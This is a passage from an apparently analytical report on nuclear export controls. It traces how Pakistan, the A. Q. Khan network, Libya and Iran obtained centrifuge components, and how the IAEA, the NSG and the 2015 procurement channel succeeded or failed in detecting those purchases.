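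Many shipments also stop on the way. A recipient in a free-trade zone can reship the goods with new documents and a new consignee, and the exporting government's records will end at the first port. Tarvainen describes controls in such zones as "minimal at best" and notes that a state may not know what passes through its own territory. Albright and colleagues estimate that some 120 countries have no general export controls. They write that following a shipment to its destination can become nearly impossible when it passes through enough front companies, freight agents and free-trade zones.

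The dual-use guidelines do not provide for visits to the place named on the license, and the supplier relies on the end user's statement and the promise about re-export. Some governments, including the American one, send officials to inspect samples of exported goods, but these are national programs that need the cooperation of the country concerned. A buyer who has sent the converters to a secret plant will not invite anyone to see them. In most cases nobody visits the declared address, although an empty warehouse there would be a strong warning.

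### What reaches the IAEA

The IAEA receives few of the records that these steps produce. The Additional Protocol requires states to report exports, but only of items in one of its annexes. That annex was based on the NSG's list of specially designed nuclear equipment, not its dual-use list.

The annex includes frequency converters specially designed for centrifuge motors. The exporting state must report each sale of these to the IAEA, with the quantity and intended location, within 60 days of the end of the quarter. A general-purpose converter that performs identically needs an export license but no report. The trading firm's 1,000 drives are general-purpose, so the IAEA would not learn of them through these reports. Even for reportable equipment, the report can arrive five months after the shipment.

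Reporting also depends on the exporting state having a protocol, and dozens of states had none in 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude only that declared nuclear material in 31 of them had stayed in peaceful use. It could not determine whether they had anything undeclared. The UN Security Council can order much fuller reporting, as it did for Iraq and later Iran, but it has done so only for countries already under suspicion.

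The agency has tried to fill the gap by asking governments for information. After Libya's secret weapons program came to light in December 2003, the IAEA set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit in November 2004. The unit collects and preserves everything the agency holds on procurement networks, so that analysts can recognize names from old cases. In 2006 the agency began asking governments for records of refused exports and of inquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled. No agreement obliges governments to provide these records. By the end of 2007 the agency had contacted some 20 states, and Tarvainen wrote that several were supplying information.

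The trading firm would show up in these records. Its ten unanswered emails are useless in ten separate sales offices, but an analyst in Vienna could see them together. However, reporting is voluntary both for companies, which tell their governments, and for governments, which tell the IAEA. The IAEA secretariat had wanted more and proposed that the governing board ask every member state for data on exports, refusals and inquiries, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendation.

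The IAEA also lacks regular access to the NSG's refusal notices. Tarvainen reported this in 2009, and VCDNP's 2025 brief describes the same deadlock. The agency has long wanted the data, but some NSG members fear that this would expose commercial secrets. Sharing the twenty or so notices issued each year would take little work, and inspectors could learn from them which buyers had worried a government enough to stop a sale.

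Analysts therefore do much of their work with public sources. The IAEA describes one analyst using industry websites, national statistics and the UN's Comtrade database, which compiles countries' trade figures by product code. The agency regularly monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts. But it checks dual-use goods such as carbon fiber, lasers and pressure gauges case by case, which suggests someone usually needs a reason to look. Neither this account nor Tarvainen's gives the number of analysts.

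### How much of a tip is procurement?

The IAEA's limited access helps explain why its inspectors rely on national intelligence services, as Baker found. National governments hold the license files, refusal notices and company tips, and can combine them with satellite pictures, intercepted messages and informants' reports.

According to Tarvainen, some states had been following signs of undeclared activity in Libya for some time before 2003. The IAEA had picked up weak indications of its own but could not tell whether they were important. The states and the IAEA may have been looking at parts of the same procurement network, and the states understood it sooner because they had more sources.

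Baker has very few cases from which to judge how well the whole system finds secret facilities. The system that includes the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under it, and a hidden plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. Baker's review also relies mainly on published reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and intelligence services seldom publish how they learned something.

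It is hard to tell how much purchase records contributed to the tips, because an intelligence service can give inspectors the coordinates of a building without explaining whether an invoice, an informant or a photograph led to it. Purchases probably contributed in many cases, since a centrifuge program that buys abroad has to deal with suppliers that governments put considerable effort into watching. But a purchase record may have started an inquiry, or it may have confirmed what a spy had already reported. Only a record that started an inquiry would support the idea that trade monitoring can find a facility that nobody suspects.

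## Pakistan and the Khan network

In December 1976 E. S. Harris, who ran the British arm of the American manufacturer Emerson Electric in Swindon, England, told the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels that an order worried him. TEAM Industries, a West German consultancy, wanted to buy frequency converters for a government ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, and Harris suspected that they would drive centrifuges. Craig (2014) reconstructed the affair from government archives in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* and found that this warning gave British officials their first indication of Pakistan's secret enrichment program. In this case the order prompted an inquiry into a program that hardly anyone had suspected.

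Harris could recognize the order because Emerson had sold similar converters to British Nuclear Fuels, which ran centrifuges. British Nuclear Fuels looked at the specification and agreed that it could only be for a centrifuge. The converters needed no export license, so Harris did not have to report the order, and he had a good reason not to, because the contract was worth £400,000 and would have saved jobs at his small firm. A maker of optical transceivers has many ordinary customers and would seldom be able to recognize a suspicious order this way.

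According to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of a British government file, the Dutch had already noticed a Pakistani approach to Emerson by October 1975, but neither they nor the Germans proposed any action. The reasons were that the converter model was unclassified, converters had many uses outside the nuclear industry, and nobody yet regarded Pakistan as a sensitive country. The first two reasons would excuse inaction on almost any dual-use item.

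By January 1977 British officials had more evidence. A British employee at an enrichment plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands, reported that Pakistan had asked for ten kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and was buying large numbers of hexafluoride-resistant valves from a Swiss firm. Together, the converters, valves and gas left little room for an innocent explanation. Yet Michael James, the energy official handling the case, had worried about looking silly if the converters turned out to be for a paper mill, and had asked whether Britain's intelligence officers were "all writing spy novels". British law also offered no apparent way to stop the sale, according to a British paper that Locke passed to a colleague at the US State Department (*UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, 1978). Emerson shipped the first converters to Rawalpindi in 1977.

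In March 1978 Harris reported a much larger inquiry, worth £2 million, from a supply agent called Weargate. This time the stated customer was a textile mill. The lie was plausible because textile machinery uses frequency converters, but Kit Burdess, a diplomat at the British embassy in Islamabad, knew that the mill could not spin cloth and made its goods from materials produced elsewhere. Burdess nevertheless advised against blocking the order, fearing that blocking it would teach Pakistan to hide its purchases better.

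The State Department doubted the British evidence, and American intelligence agencies had found no sign of a centrifuge program. They were watching Pakistan's attempt to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the other route to a bomb. The manufacturer and the trade officials therefore recognized the program well before the intelligence services did, but their governments hesitated to act without confirmation from those services. The orders were evidence of the program but didn't show where the enrichment plant was. One named an ordnance factory and the next a textile mill, while the plant was being built at Kahuta, outside Islamabad.

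### Britain invents a frequency threshold

Britain first tried to close the gap with a design test. In July 1978 the energy secretary told Parliament that export controls covered equipment "specially designed" for gas centrifuges (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978). The test followed the NSG's trigger list, but it did not settle whether the controls covered Emerson's converters. According to a paper in the Foreign Office's files, the patented features of the design were not specific to centrifuges (*Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, 2023).

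On November 9, 1978 the British government instead put all converters with a multiphase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz under license, whatever they had been designed for. Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) gives the range. The NSG's dual-use list, created fourteen years after the British control, used the same range for converters until that entry was overhauled in the early 2010s.

Part of the order had already been shipped. Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, had been asking about the converters since the summer, and officials assured him that a shipment in August 1978 was a common power supply unrelated to the contract. In July 1979 he told the House of Commons that a third of the order had reached Pakistan. The new trade minister did not dispute the figure. When Allaun asked why he had received the earlier assurance, the minister replied that he could not account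 for the previous government's decision, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979).

A press report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) described a contract for 12 large converters at £1.25 million, or roughly £100,000 each. Converters that large can presumably feed whole blocks of centrifuges. The size of the order would not have alarmed a customs officer, unlike the trading firm's order for 1,000 small drives in the earlier example. Only the converters' specification would have stood out.

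Officials disagreed about whether the control was worth having. One letter, summarized in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), objected that converters had many industrial uses, that licensing them would require a great many decisions about end use, and that a refusal might only cause delay because several other countries made them. The paper that defended Emerson's design went further, arguing that Pakistan already had similar converters from the earlier contract, engineers trained to repair them, and enough information to have an ordinary electronics firm make copies. That paper also dwelt on the jobs Emerson would lose, so it was hardly neutral. According to *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), a note on the other side held that Pakistan would need much longer to learn to make converters than to buy them.

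Both predictions were partly right. Britain asked other supplier governments to stop similar sales so that Pakistan could not take its order elsewhere, and the United States had made about 300 diplomatic protests of its own by August 1981. The declassified cables in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* show that the response was uneven. West German officials thought their controls were more than adequate and halted converter exports only after a series of protests. Swiss centrifuge rotors never reached Pakistan, but 1,000 French rotor bellows did. Britain decided not to approach the Soviet Union, which it did not trust to put non-proliferation first. The State Department did not believe that China would help Pakistan, a serious misjudgment if later press reports are right that China had begun doing so in 1976.

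Pakistan also bought through third countries. Henderson (2004), who investigated the trade as a journalist at the time, reports in *Musharraf's Mess* that converters bought in Canada went to a trading company in Dubai in 1980. Emerson received another possible order that year. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes officials discussing whether to amend the export order again, which suggests that the converters then on offer were outside the range they had set two years earlier.

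Pakistan's remaining option was to buy components and build the converters itself. Albright and colleagues say that states trying to copy a controlled product commonly import its less sensitive subcomponents, which seldom need a license. American officials counted it as a gain when Pakistan had to make its own equipment, because its engineers were inexperienced and the work would take longer. In 1981 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed that the tighter controls had delayed the enrichment program by two years. The agency was assessing its own work, and the CIA had already warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might succeed in acquiring the main missing components. Still, some delay is plausible, and the Foreign Office had hoped for no more than that.

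### A centrifuge plant to order

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, ran Pakistan's enrichment program. The suppliers and middlemen he gathered in the 1970s and 1980s later helped him sell the same technology abroad. Iran and North Korea were customers, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya approached Khan in 1997. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, Libya ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, for which the network would have to buy or make about a million parts.

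No single country could discreetly supply all of that, so Khan's associates divided the work. The organizer was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whose family company had once sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Much of what is known about the arrangement comes from Tahir's account to the Malaysian police, which the Inspector General of Police (2004) published in summary.

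In 2001 Tahir offered SCOPE, an engineering company near Kuala Lumpur, a contract to make what he described as oil and gas components. The company set up a workshop with about 30 staff. Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to run the technical side, and Tinner bought machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan. SCOPE made 14 kinds of parts from aluminum bars and tubes and shipped them to a Dubai trading company in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Tinner collected the drawings after each part was finished, telling the staff that he was protecting trade secrets, and he took his computer's hard disk when he left. The order was worth 13 million ringgit, or about $3.4 million.

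Turkish companies supplied the network's electrical components. The Wisconsin Project's *Turkey Transshipment Chronology*, a list compiled by an American group that tracks arms-related trade, cites November 2005 reports that two of them had bought 40,084 ring magnets from Germany and sent 20,000 to a company in Dubai and the rest to Pakistan. That month, a Turkish customs investigation reportedly found that local firms had passed on millions of dollars' worth of components to Libya, including ring magnets, frequency converters and centrifuge motors. A ring magnet at the top of a centrifuge holds the rotor upright without touching it, usually by pulling on a second magnet or a piece of iron fixed to the rotor. At two magnets per centrifuge, 20,000 would equip Libya's 10,000 machines, though the match may be a coincidence, since the reports do not give the design.

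The pipework was to come from Tradefin, an engineering company outside Johannesburg that spent three years building a two-story steel system to feed gas through 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Tradefin's owner had worked in South Africa's enrichment program and admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, though he said he did not know whose.

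Libya was also to have its own workshop, which the network called Machine Shop 1001, to make parts that it could not obtain abroad. The equipment came from Spain and Italy, and Libyan technicians traveled to Spain to learn to run a lathe.

### How the parts got past the lists

| Method | Example | Entry it defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below a threshold | 300 tons of ordinary aluminum alloy for SCOPE | High-strength aluminum, on the dual-use list |
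| Parts instead of assemblies | Loose ring magnets bought through Turkey | Magnetic bearing assemblies, on the trigger list |
| False end user | Pipework said to be for a refinery | Piping for centrifuge cascades, on the trigger list |
| Transshipment | Converters and motors sent on to Libya by Turkish firms | Frequency converters, on both lists, and centrifuge motor parts, on the trigger list |
| Making parts from imported metal and machine tools | Casings and molecular pumps from SCOPE | Centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, on the trigger list |

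The dual-use entry for aluminum alloys starts at a strength of 460 megapascals. The common structural grades 6061 and 6082 reach little more than 300, but SCOPE could use them for casings, which don't spin and need far less strength than rotors. The Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer sold SCOPE the 300 tons, and neither company needed a government's permission. Because the entry is written for rotors, it leaves most of the metal in a centrifuge plant uncontrolled.

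The trigger list covered the metal once it had been made into casings and pumps, but Malaysia was not a member of the NSG, and its nuclear licensing law had no provision for such parts. Malaysian experts who studied photographs of the parts would not say that they came from a centrifuge, arguing that they could fit many industrial machines and that nobody could be sure without seeing more of the assembly. American and European officials replied that the parts had few uses outside enrichment, according to the Taipei Times (2004).

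The Malaysian police had an interest in clearing a local company, but the experts were right that a single part proves little. The quantities reveal more. The cargo that Italy later seized held 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. These must have been parts for 2,208 copies of one machine, and someone who saw the whole packing list could have worked that out without knowing what the parts did. The parts of a large computer network also come in fairly fixed proportions, so a full list of a buyer's orders would reveal more than any one item on it.

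The network could easily invent false end users. Tahir said the South African pipework was for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates. The middleman, Gerhard Wisser, later told the police he "couldn't quite believe it", but he had an expensive divorce to pay for and stood to earn a $1 million commission. South Africa belonged to the NSG by then, so an honest export application would have gone to a government that controlled such pipework.

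Pakistan's current buyers can quickly replace a blacklisted supplier. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* reports that the United States blacklisted Pegasus, a trading company in the Emirates, in March 2020, and a successor called Odyssey had a business license by May. After the United States listed Odyssey in February 2022, a third company, Taantu, appeared within weeks and made more than 40 shipments to the same Pakistani customer in the second half of that year. The researchers found the successors by comparing commercial shipping records, company registers and website registrations, but they already knew which network they were looking for.

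Transshipment can get around export controls whether or not an item is listed. Someone in Dubai relabeled the Malaysian parts as "used machinery", according to OODA Loop, a news and analysis site. The packing list for an earlier SCOPE consignment gave the address of one Dubai company, but the shipment went to another on Tinner's instructions. About three quarters of the world's countries and territories are outside the NSG, according to Albright and colleagues, so there are many places to transship goods. But the components also passed through Turkey, which was a member.

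Of these methods, making parts from raw metal evades export controls most thoroughly, because no finished centrifuge part crosses the border of a country that controls them. It worked well for the stationary parts and badly for the rotors. In late 2000 a Dubai company sent Tradefin a lathe for making rotor tubes. The lathe sat idle for months and went back at the end of 2001, and investigators later found it in Libya. Tradefin's lawyer said that the special steel for the rotors was not available in South Africa. The Malaysian cargo contained no rotors either. If the lawyer was right, the shortage of one controlled metal hindered the network more than all the controls on finished parts did, although the shortage may have been due as much to the market as to export licensing.

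### What exposed the network

Agents inside the network gave Western governments their best information about it. RUSI reports that they had informants there by the time of the Libyan deal. OODA Loop, citing American officials, adds that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE workshop and that satellites followed the parts to Dubai. The network loaded them there onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya. Officials who briefed reporters at the end of 2003 said only that American and British intelligence services had discovered the cargo in late September, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). They were probably vague on purpose. RUSI points out that the seizure let the two governments show what they knew without revealing how they knew it.

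On October 4, 2003, the BBC China went to the Italian port of Taranto, a diversion the German government and the shipping company had agreed to. American and Italian officials told the captain which container numbers to unload. They took off five containers, which held parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

The published accounts therefore show a clear role for human sources and satellites, but not for signals intelligence. Intercepted calls and emails may well have mattered, since Tahir ran much of the business by telephone, but agencies seldom admit to interception, and outsiders cannot say how much it contributed.

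Trade controls seem to have played no part in finding the shipment. None of these accounts mentions a license application, a refusal notice or a supplier who raised the alarm, because the metal was not on a list, the workshop was in a country without the relevant controls, and the staff believed they were making oilfield parts. A SCOPE spokeswoman said after the scandal that the company would have no reason to turn down a similar order. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that the American government credited the interception to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states that cooperate to stop suspicious cargoes. The initiative helps governments act on a tip about a ship, but the tip has to come from someone else.

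The tip about the BBC China was good but incomplete. One container of parts for an advanced centrifuge stayed aboard and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an inspectors' report described in the Mail & Guardian. Tahir told the police that a Turkish consignment on the same ship also went through, and that two weeks after the seizure he sent on Turkish electrical cabinets and voltage regulators without trouble. The inspectors at Taranto had access to the whole ship but were looking for particular containers, and they missed the other shipments on board.

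David Albright called the affair "a major failure of export controls" and of intelligence in January 2004, according to Zawya (2004). A senior American official answered that Washington had known of Libya's efforts, which is compatible with Albright's criticism. The SCOPE cargo was the fourth to leave the workshop, and Khan had been selling centrifuge technology for more than a decade. It is unclear from the published accounts when the agents got inside, or whether their governments let earlier shipments pass to learn more.

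Purchase records became useful after the seizure showed investigators where to look. The cargo helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons program in December 2003, and American investigators there found the rotor lathe, along with import and export records that led to Tradefin. At Washington's request, the South African police made inquiries, but they could establish only that the company had imported one lathe and sent it back. The pipework had never left the factory, so there was no export to find. The police returned with search warrants in September 2004 and found the pipework packed in 11 shipping containers, awaiting a delivery address.

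## Iran's purchases and the procurement channel of 2015 to 2025

Iran bought from Khan's network ten years before Libya did. While Libya ordered a finished plant, Iran bought drawings, samples and a first batch of parts, then trained its own companies to make centrifuges. Once those companies could make a part, it no longer appeared in other countries' export records, so Iran's purchases became less informative as its program grew.

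### From a one-page offer to home-made rotors

In 1987 middlemen gave Iranian officials a handwritten one-page offer of drawings, a disassembled sample centrifuge, materials for 2,000 more, vacuum equipment, electric drives and a workshop. The offer also included equipment for casting uranium metal, which is much more useful for a bomb than for a power station. Iran showed the page to the IAEA in 2005 and said it had taken only drawings and the parts of one or two machines. In the mid-1990s it obtained parts for about 500 first-generation centrifuges, which it now calls the IR-1, and drawings of a better Pakistani design, the P-2.

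Iran also approached ordinary suppliers. In the early 1990s the Physics Research Center, a Tehran institute with military ties, sought ring magnets, vacuum equipment and a balancing machine in the name of Sharif University. Iran later told the IAEA that the university had wanted the magnets for physics experiments, and in 2008 the agency found nothing in Iran's answers that contradicted the stated uses. A university is good cover because its laboratories buy small amounts of many kinds of goods.

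Export controls hindered Iran, as the NSG's refusal notices show. But the public learned of the enrichment site at Natanz from an exile opposition group, which named it in August 2002, and Western intelligence services may already have known of it. Inspectors who visited the following February found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant, and underground halls that Iran planned to fill with more than 50,000.

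By then Iranian workshops were making most IR-1 parts themselves from imported high-strength aluminum and maraging steel. They could make the aluminum rotor tubes, the step at which Khan's South African contractor had failed for Libya. Iran could not form maraging steel into tubes for the P-2's rotor, so an Iranian contractor turned to carbon fiber. According to the Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch page *Iran's Centrifuges*, the IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges derive from the P-2, and the rotors of later models are probably made entirely of carbon fiber.

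Iran had replaced one listed material with another, and the IR-2m still needed a maraging steel bellows between its two tubes. Iran opened its own carbon-fiber factory in 2011, but making fiber good enough for rotors is much harder than making it for sports equipment, and the factory probably did not meet the need at first.

Iran also began with foreign frequency converters before making its own. It learned that a hostile government could sabotage equipment as well as block its sale. In January 2007 the head of its atomic energy organization said that 50 centrifuges had blown up because somebody had tampered with imported power supplies. By the time of Stuxnet, Natanz was using both Iranian and Finnish converters. The transistors and control chips in a home-made converter are general electronics that the nuclear lists mostly do not cover.

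Iran still had to import many goods that are hard to copy well, including accurate pressure gauges, high-vacuum valves, good carbon fiber and precision machine tools. Albright and colleagues devote a chapter to states that try to duplicate pressure gauges, which suggests how hard foreign ones are to obtain.

### The case of the 1,185 pressure gauges

The uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge cascade is at very low pressure, and operators must constantly measure it to keep the machines from crashing. They use pressure transducers, gauges that turn pressure into an electrical signal. The dual-use list covers accurate transducers whose sensing parts resist the gas. Chip factories also need these gauges in large numbers, and MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes them for that market.

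In 2005, Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, began doing business with Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, an Iranian buyer. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, Jamili's company, Nicaro Engineering, bought for Eyvaz Technic, an Iranian firm that supplied vacuum equipment to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Eyvaz also provided gauges to Kalaye Electric, which tested centrifuges in Tehran.

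American law banned sales of the gauges to Iran and required a license to sell them to China. Employees of MKS's Shanghai subsidiary evaded these rules by obtaining licenses in the names of Chinese companies that were not the real customers. The gauges left the United States under those licenses, and Cheng sent them on to Iran. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, he supplied 1,185 of them from 2009 to 2011. He made the first four shipments in 2009, while Iran was secretly building Fordow.

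Besides the gauges, Cheng sold vacuum valves, titanium sheets and tubes, and electronic switches to Jamili, according to Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016). Prosecutors had his emails and chat records, which showed that he knew the gauges were for Kalaye and that he had used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to raise his profits.

After the gauges had been shipped, the authorities arrested one of the Shanghai employees in 2012 and charged Cheng in 2013. The company was not a target and cooperated with the investigation. Britain extradited Cheng in December 2014, and in January 2016 a Boston judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Jamili never stood trial because the United States dropped the charges against him that month as part of a prisoner swap. Cheng's lawyer called this unfair and described Jamili as the "instigator",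 according to RFE/RL's *Jailed Man Complains U.S. Freed Iranian Co-Defendant In Swap Deal*.

The number of gauges is uncertain. *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, from ICE, the American customs and immigration agency that investigated, puts it at "nearly 2,000". The higher figure may include orders outside the criminal counts. According to Iran Times' *Chinese man charged with supplying Iran transducers* (2014), prosecutors also produced a photograph of President Ahmadinejad touring Natanz that showed two of the gauges. Such a photograph can establish that a type of gauge reached the plant, but hardly who sold it.

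The licensing system recorded these sales, but with false customer names. An official reading the licenses would have seen a common industrial instrument going to companies in China, where many factories use it. A visit to one of the companies named as end users could have exposed the fraud.

### Guessing the size of a plant from its orders

Dividing the number of parts ordered by the number each centrifuge uses gives an estimate of a plant's size, but four Iranian orders and inquiries show that this estimate can be far off.

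| Purchase or inquiry | Centrifuges it implies | What Iran had |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for about 500 IR-1s, mid-1990s | 500 | More than 100 installed in early 2003, with halls for over 50,000 |
| Inquiry for about 4,000 magnets for the P-2 design, disclosed in 2004 | 2,000 | About 1,000 IR-2m machines, almost a decade later |
| 1,185 pressure gauges, 2009–2011 | 1,200 to 13,000 | About 8,000 at Natanz in late 2011 |
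| Inquiry for 100,000 ring magnets, published in 2013 | 50,000 | About 19,000 in 2015 |

The estimate from the gauges depends on how many the engineers installed in each cascade. Iran's standard cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. With one gauge on every stage, 1,185 gauges would serve 79 cascades, or about 13,000 machines. With one on every centrifuge, they would serve only seven cascades. The true figure was inside this range, but the range was too wide to be of much use to a government. An outsider also could not tell how many of the gauges were spares, or how Iran divided them between Natanz and Fordow.

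Magnets look easier to convert into a centrifuge count, since each IR-1 uses two. The Institute for Science and International Security published an Iranian company's inquiry to Chinese suppliers for 100,000 magnets. Critics replied that they were a cheap ceramic type also used in loudspeakers. The inquiry also doesn't establish that Iran bought them. When the IAEA asked about earlier magnets for the P-2 design, Iran explained that the contractor had hinted at larger orders to interest the supplier. This explanation is convenient for Iran but also quite believable, since buyers often mention larger orders to get a discount.

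Home production makes estimates based on purchases too low. Nobody could have predicted halls for 50,000 centrifuges from parts for 500, because Iran meant to make the rest itself. Later figures remained far below that plan. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports the think tank's estimate that Iran lost nearly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites in June 2025.

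These comparisons are possible only because inspectors were counting centrifuges at declared plants. For a hidden plant, there is no count to check an estimate against. In September 2009, American, British and French leaders revealed Fordow, which had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials said intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years, and did not say that a purchase had led them to it. Orders for parts were better evidence that Iran was expanding its program than of how large any one plant would be.

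### One lawful route for listed goods

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and set up a procurement channel for Iran's imports. From January 2016, states needed the Council's approval before letting a listed nuclear or dual-use item go to Iran, even for a civilian buyer such as a carmaker. A purchase outside the channel broke the rules whatever its purpose, so an investigator who found a listed frequency converter without an approval no longer had to prove that it was for centrifuges.

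*Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group, states that a company had to apply through its government, which sent the Council a proposal naming the item, the exporter, the importer and the address where the goods would be used. Iran's atomic energy organization had to certify the stated use of nuclear goods, and its industry ministry had to do the same for all other goods. A false address would therefore have been a false statement by the Iranian state, which is much more serious than a lie by a front company.

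Iran sat on the working group that reviewed its own purchases, along with the other parties to the deal and a European Union representative as coordinator. It could not force a sale through, because approval required consensus. But its seat may have made the other members reluctant to explain objections that rested on secret intelligence.

The group had 20 working days to make a recommendation and could extend this to 30. If it recommended refusal, two members could refer the case to the Joint Commission, which supervised the deal and had ten more working days. The Council then had five working days to decide. Albright and Stricker (2016, updated 2017) argue in *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* that this was far too quick. Officials told them that each national agency typically had one to five days to review a proposal, and a sale that nobody opposed in time went through.

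The channel handled few cases. A United Nations presentation (2017) gives the early totals, and the *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021) and *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) give later ones. The facilitator was the diplomat who ran the process for the Council.

| Total by | Proposals | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
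| July 2017 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| June 2021 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| June 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Five governments made all 52 proposals, which took an average of 50 calendar days to process. The last proposal arrived in the first half of 2021 or just before. The working group kept meeting after that, and by May 2025 it had held 99 meetings and had no proposals under review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

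The early proposals covered machine tools, frequency converters, carbon fiber, capacitors, a measuring machine and a pump. Albright and Stricker found that about two thirds of the first 16 came from Germany, and that some seemed to involve equipment that Germany had refused to export before the deal. Six were for Iran's car industry and two for oil and gas. The other intended users included an aluminum can maker, a cement maker, and the dental and pharmaceutical industries. These are plausible customers for such goods, but Albright and Stricker point out that Iran and other states have used several of the same industries as fronts.

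Some of the most sensitive work did not need approval. Russia and China had won exemptions for converting part of Fordow to make non-uranium isotopes and for rebuilding a reactor at Arak, and equipment for light-water reactors was also exempt. For exempt work, the exporting state only had to notify the Council. In the six months to June 2024, the Council received 14 such notifications, all for light-water reactors, and no proposals for approval.

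### Did the channel verify anything?

The exporting state had to have the right to check its dual-use goods in Iran, which the ordinary NSG guidelines do not provide for. By mid-2017, no country had reported using this right. Only the exporting state held it, so Germany could not inspect goods sold by a Chinese company. Albright and Stricker wanted any member of the working group to be able to inspect. Without visits, the channel checked little more than whether an application was plausible and complete.

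The procurement channel was also poorly placed to find purchases that nobody had submitted. In January 2017 a UN official told the Security Council that the Secretary-General had received no report of nuclear-related transfers outside the channel (UN Security Council 2017). That is weak evidence that there were none, because states shared little procurement information with the UN. Albright and Stricker describe two cases in which Iran's atomic energy organization sought sensitive goods beyond what the deal allowed. In both, a government detected the requests and made clear that it would refuse them. Iran did not have to report such requests, so it could have tried elsewhere.

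Victoria Cheng's *Case Study on smuggling sensitive U.S.-origin items through Chinese front companies* (2024) describes a buying operation that ran alongside the channel for more than four years. American prosecutors say that from 2007 until at least July 2020, a group led by Baoxia Liu used Chinese front companies to buy goods from 15 American companies for makers of Iranian missiles and drones. Most of the goods were electronics outside the nuclear lists. The group also bought a multi-filament winder, which lays fiber around a form as some rotor-making machines do. It listed false end users on the American export declarations, and a search of trade databases for its companies found nothing.

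The 52 proposed purchases of listed goods can hardly have covered the needs of Iran's large car and oil industries over nearly ten years. By Choi and Yang's count, NSG members refused Iran more exports per year between 1993 and 2012 than it sought per year through the channel. Some of the demand must have disappeared after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, which deterred banks and suppliers. Smuggled goods and substitutes probably met the rest, in proportions that outsiders cannot measure.

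The channel mainly served as a lawful route for purchases, and it was a fairly good one. It gave honest buyers a reason to identify themselves and would have made an unapproved shipment easy to condemn, but someone else had to find that shipment. Inspectors were responsible for finding hidden plants. The deal also let them monitor Iran's manufacture of rotors and bellows, which was the right way to deal with home production. Iran stopped the extra inspections in February 2021 and later removed the monitoring equipment. Frazier's report quotes the IAEA's conclusion that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

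### The restored sanctions

France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of breaking the 2015 nuclear deal and used one of its clauses to bring back the earlier UN sanctions on September 27, 2025. The old resolutions ban nearly all sales of listed nuclear and dual-use goods to Iran, which closed the lawful route for buying them. They also provide for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations.

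The panel has never begun work because the Council, which appoints members by consensus, did not approve the Secretary-General's nominees. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia argues that restoring the sanctions was illegal and that resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, which would leave the Council no basis to discuss the matter (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

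Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) quotes the American deputy ambassador's charge that the two countries want to stop reports that would implicate them. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but Russia also ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024. The Associated Press mentions the option of a monitoring team of Western governments, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. Such a team could collect and publish intelligence, though it could expect little help from Chinese customs.

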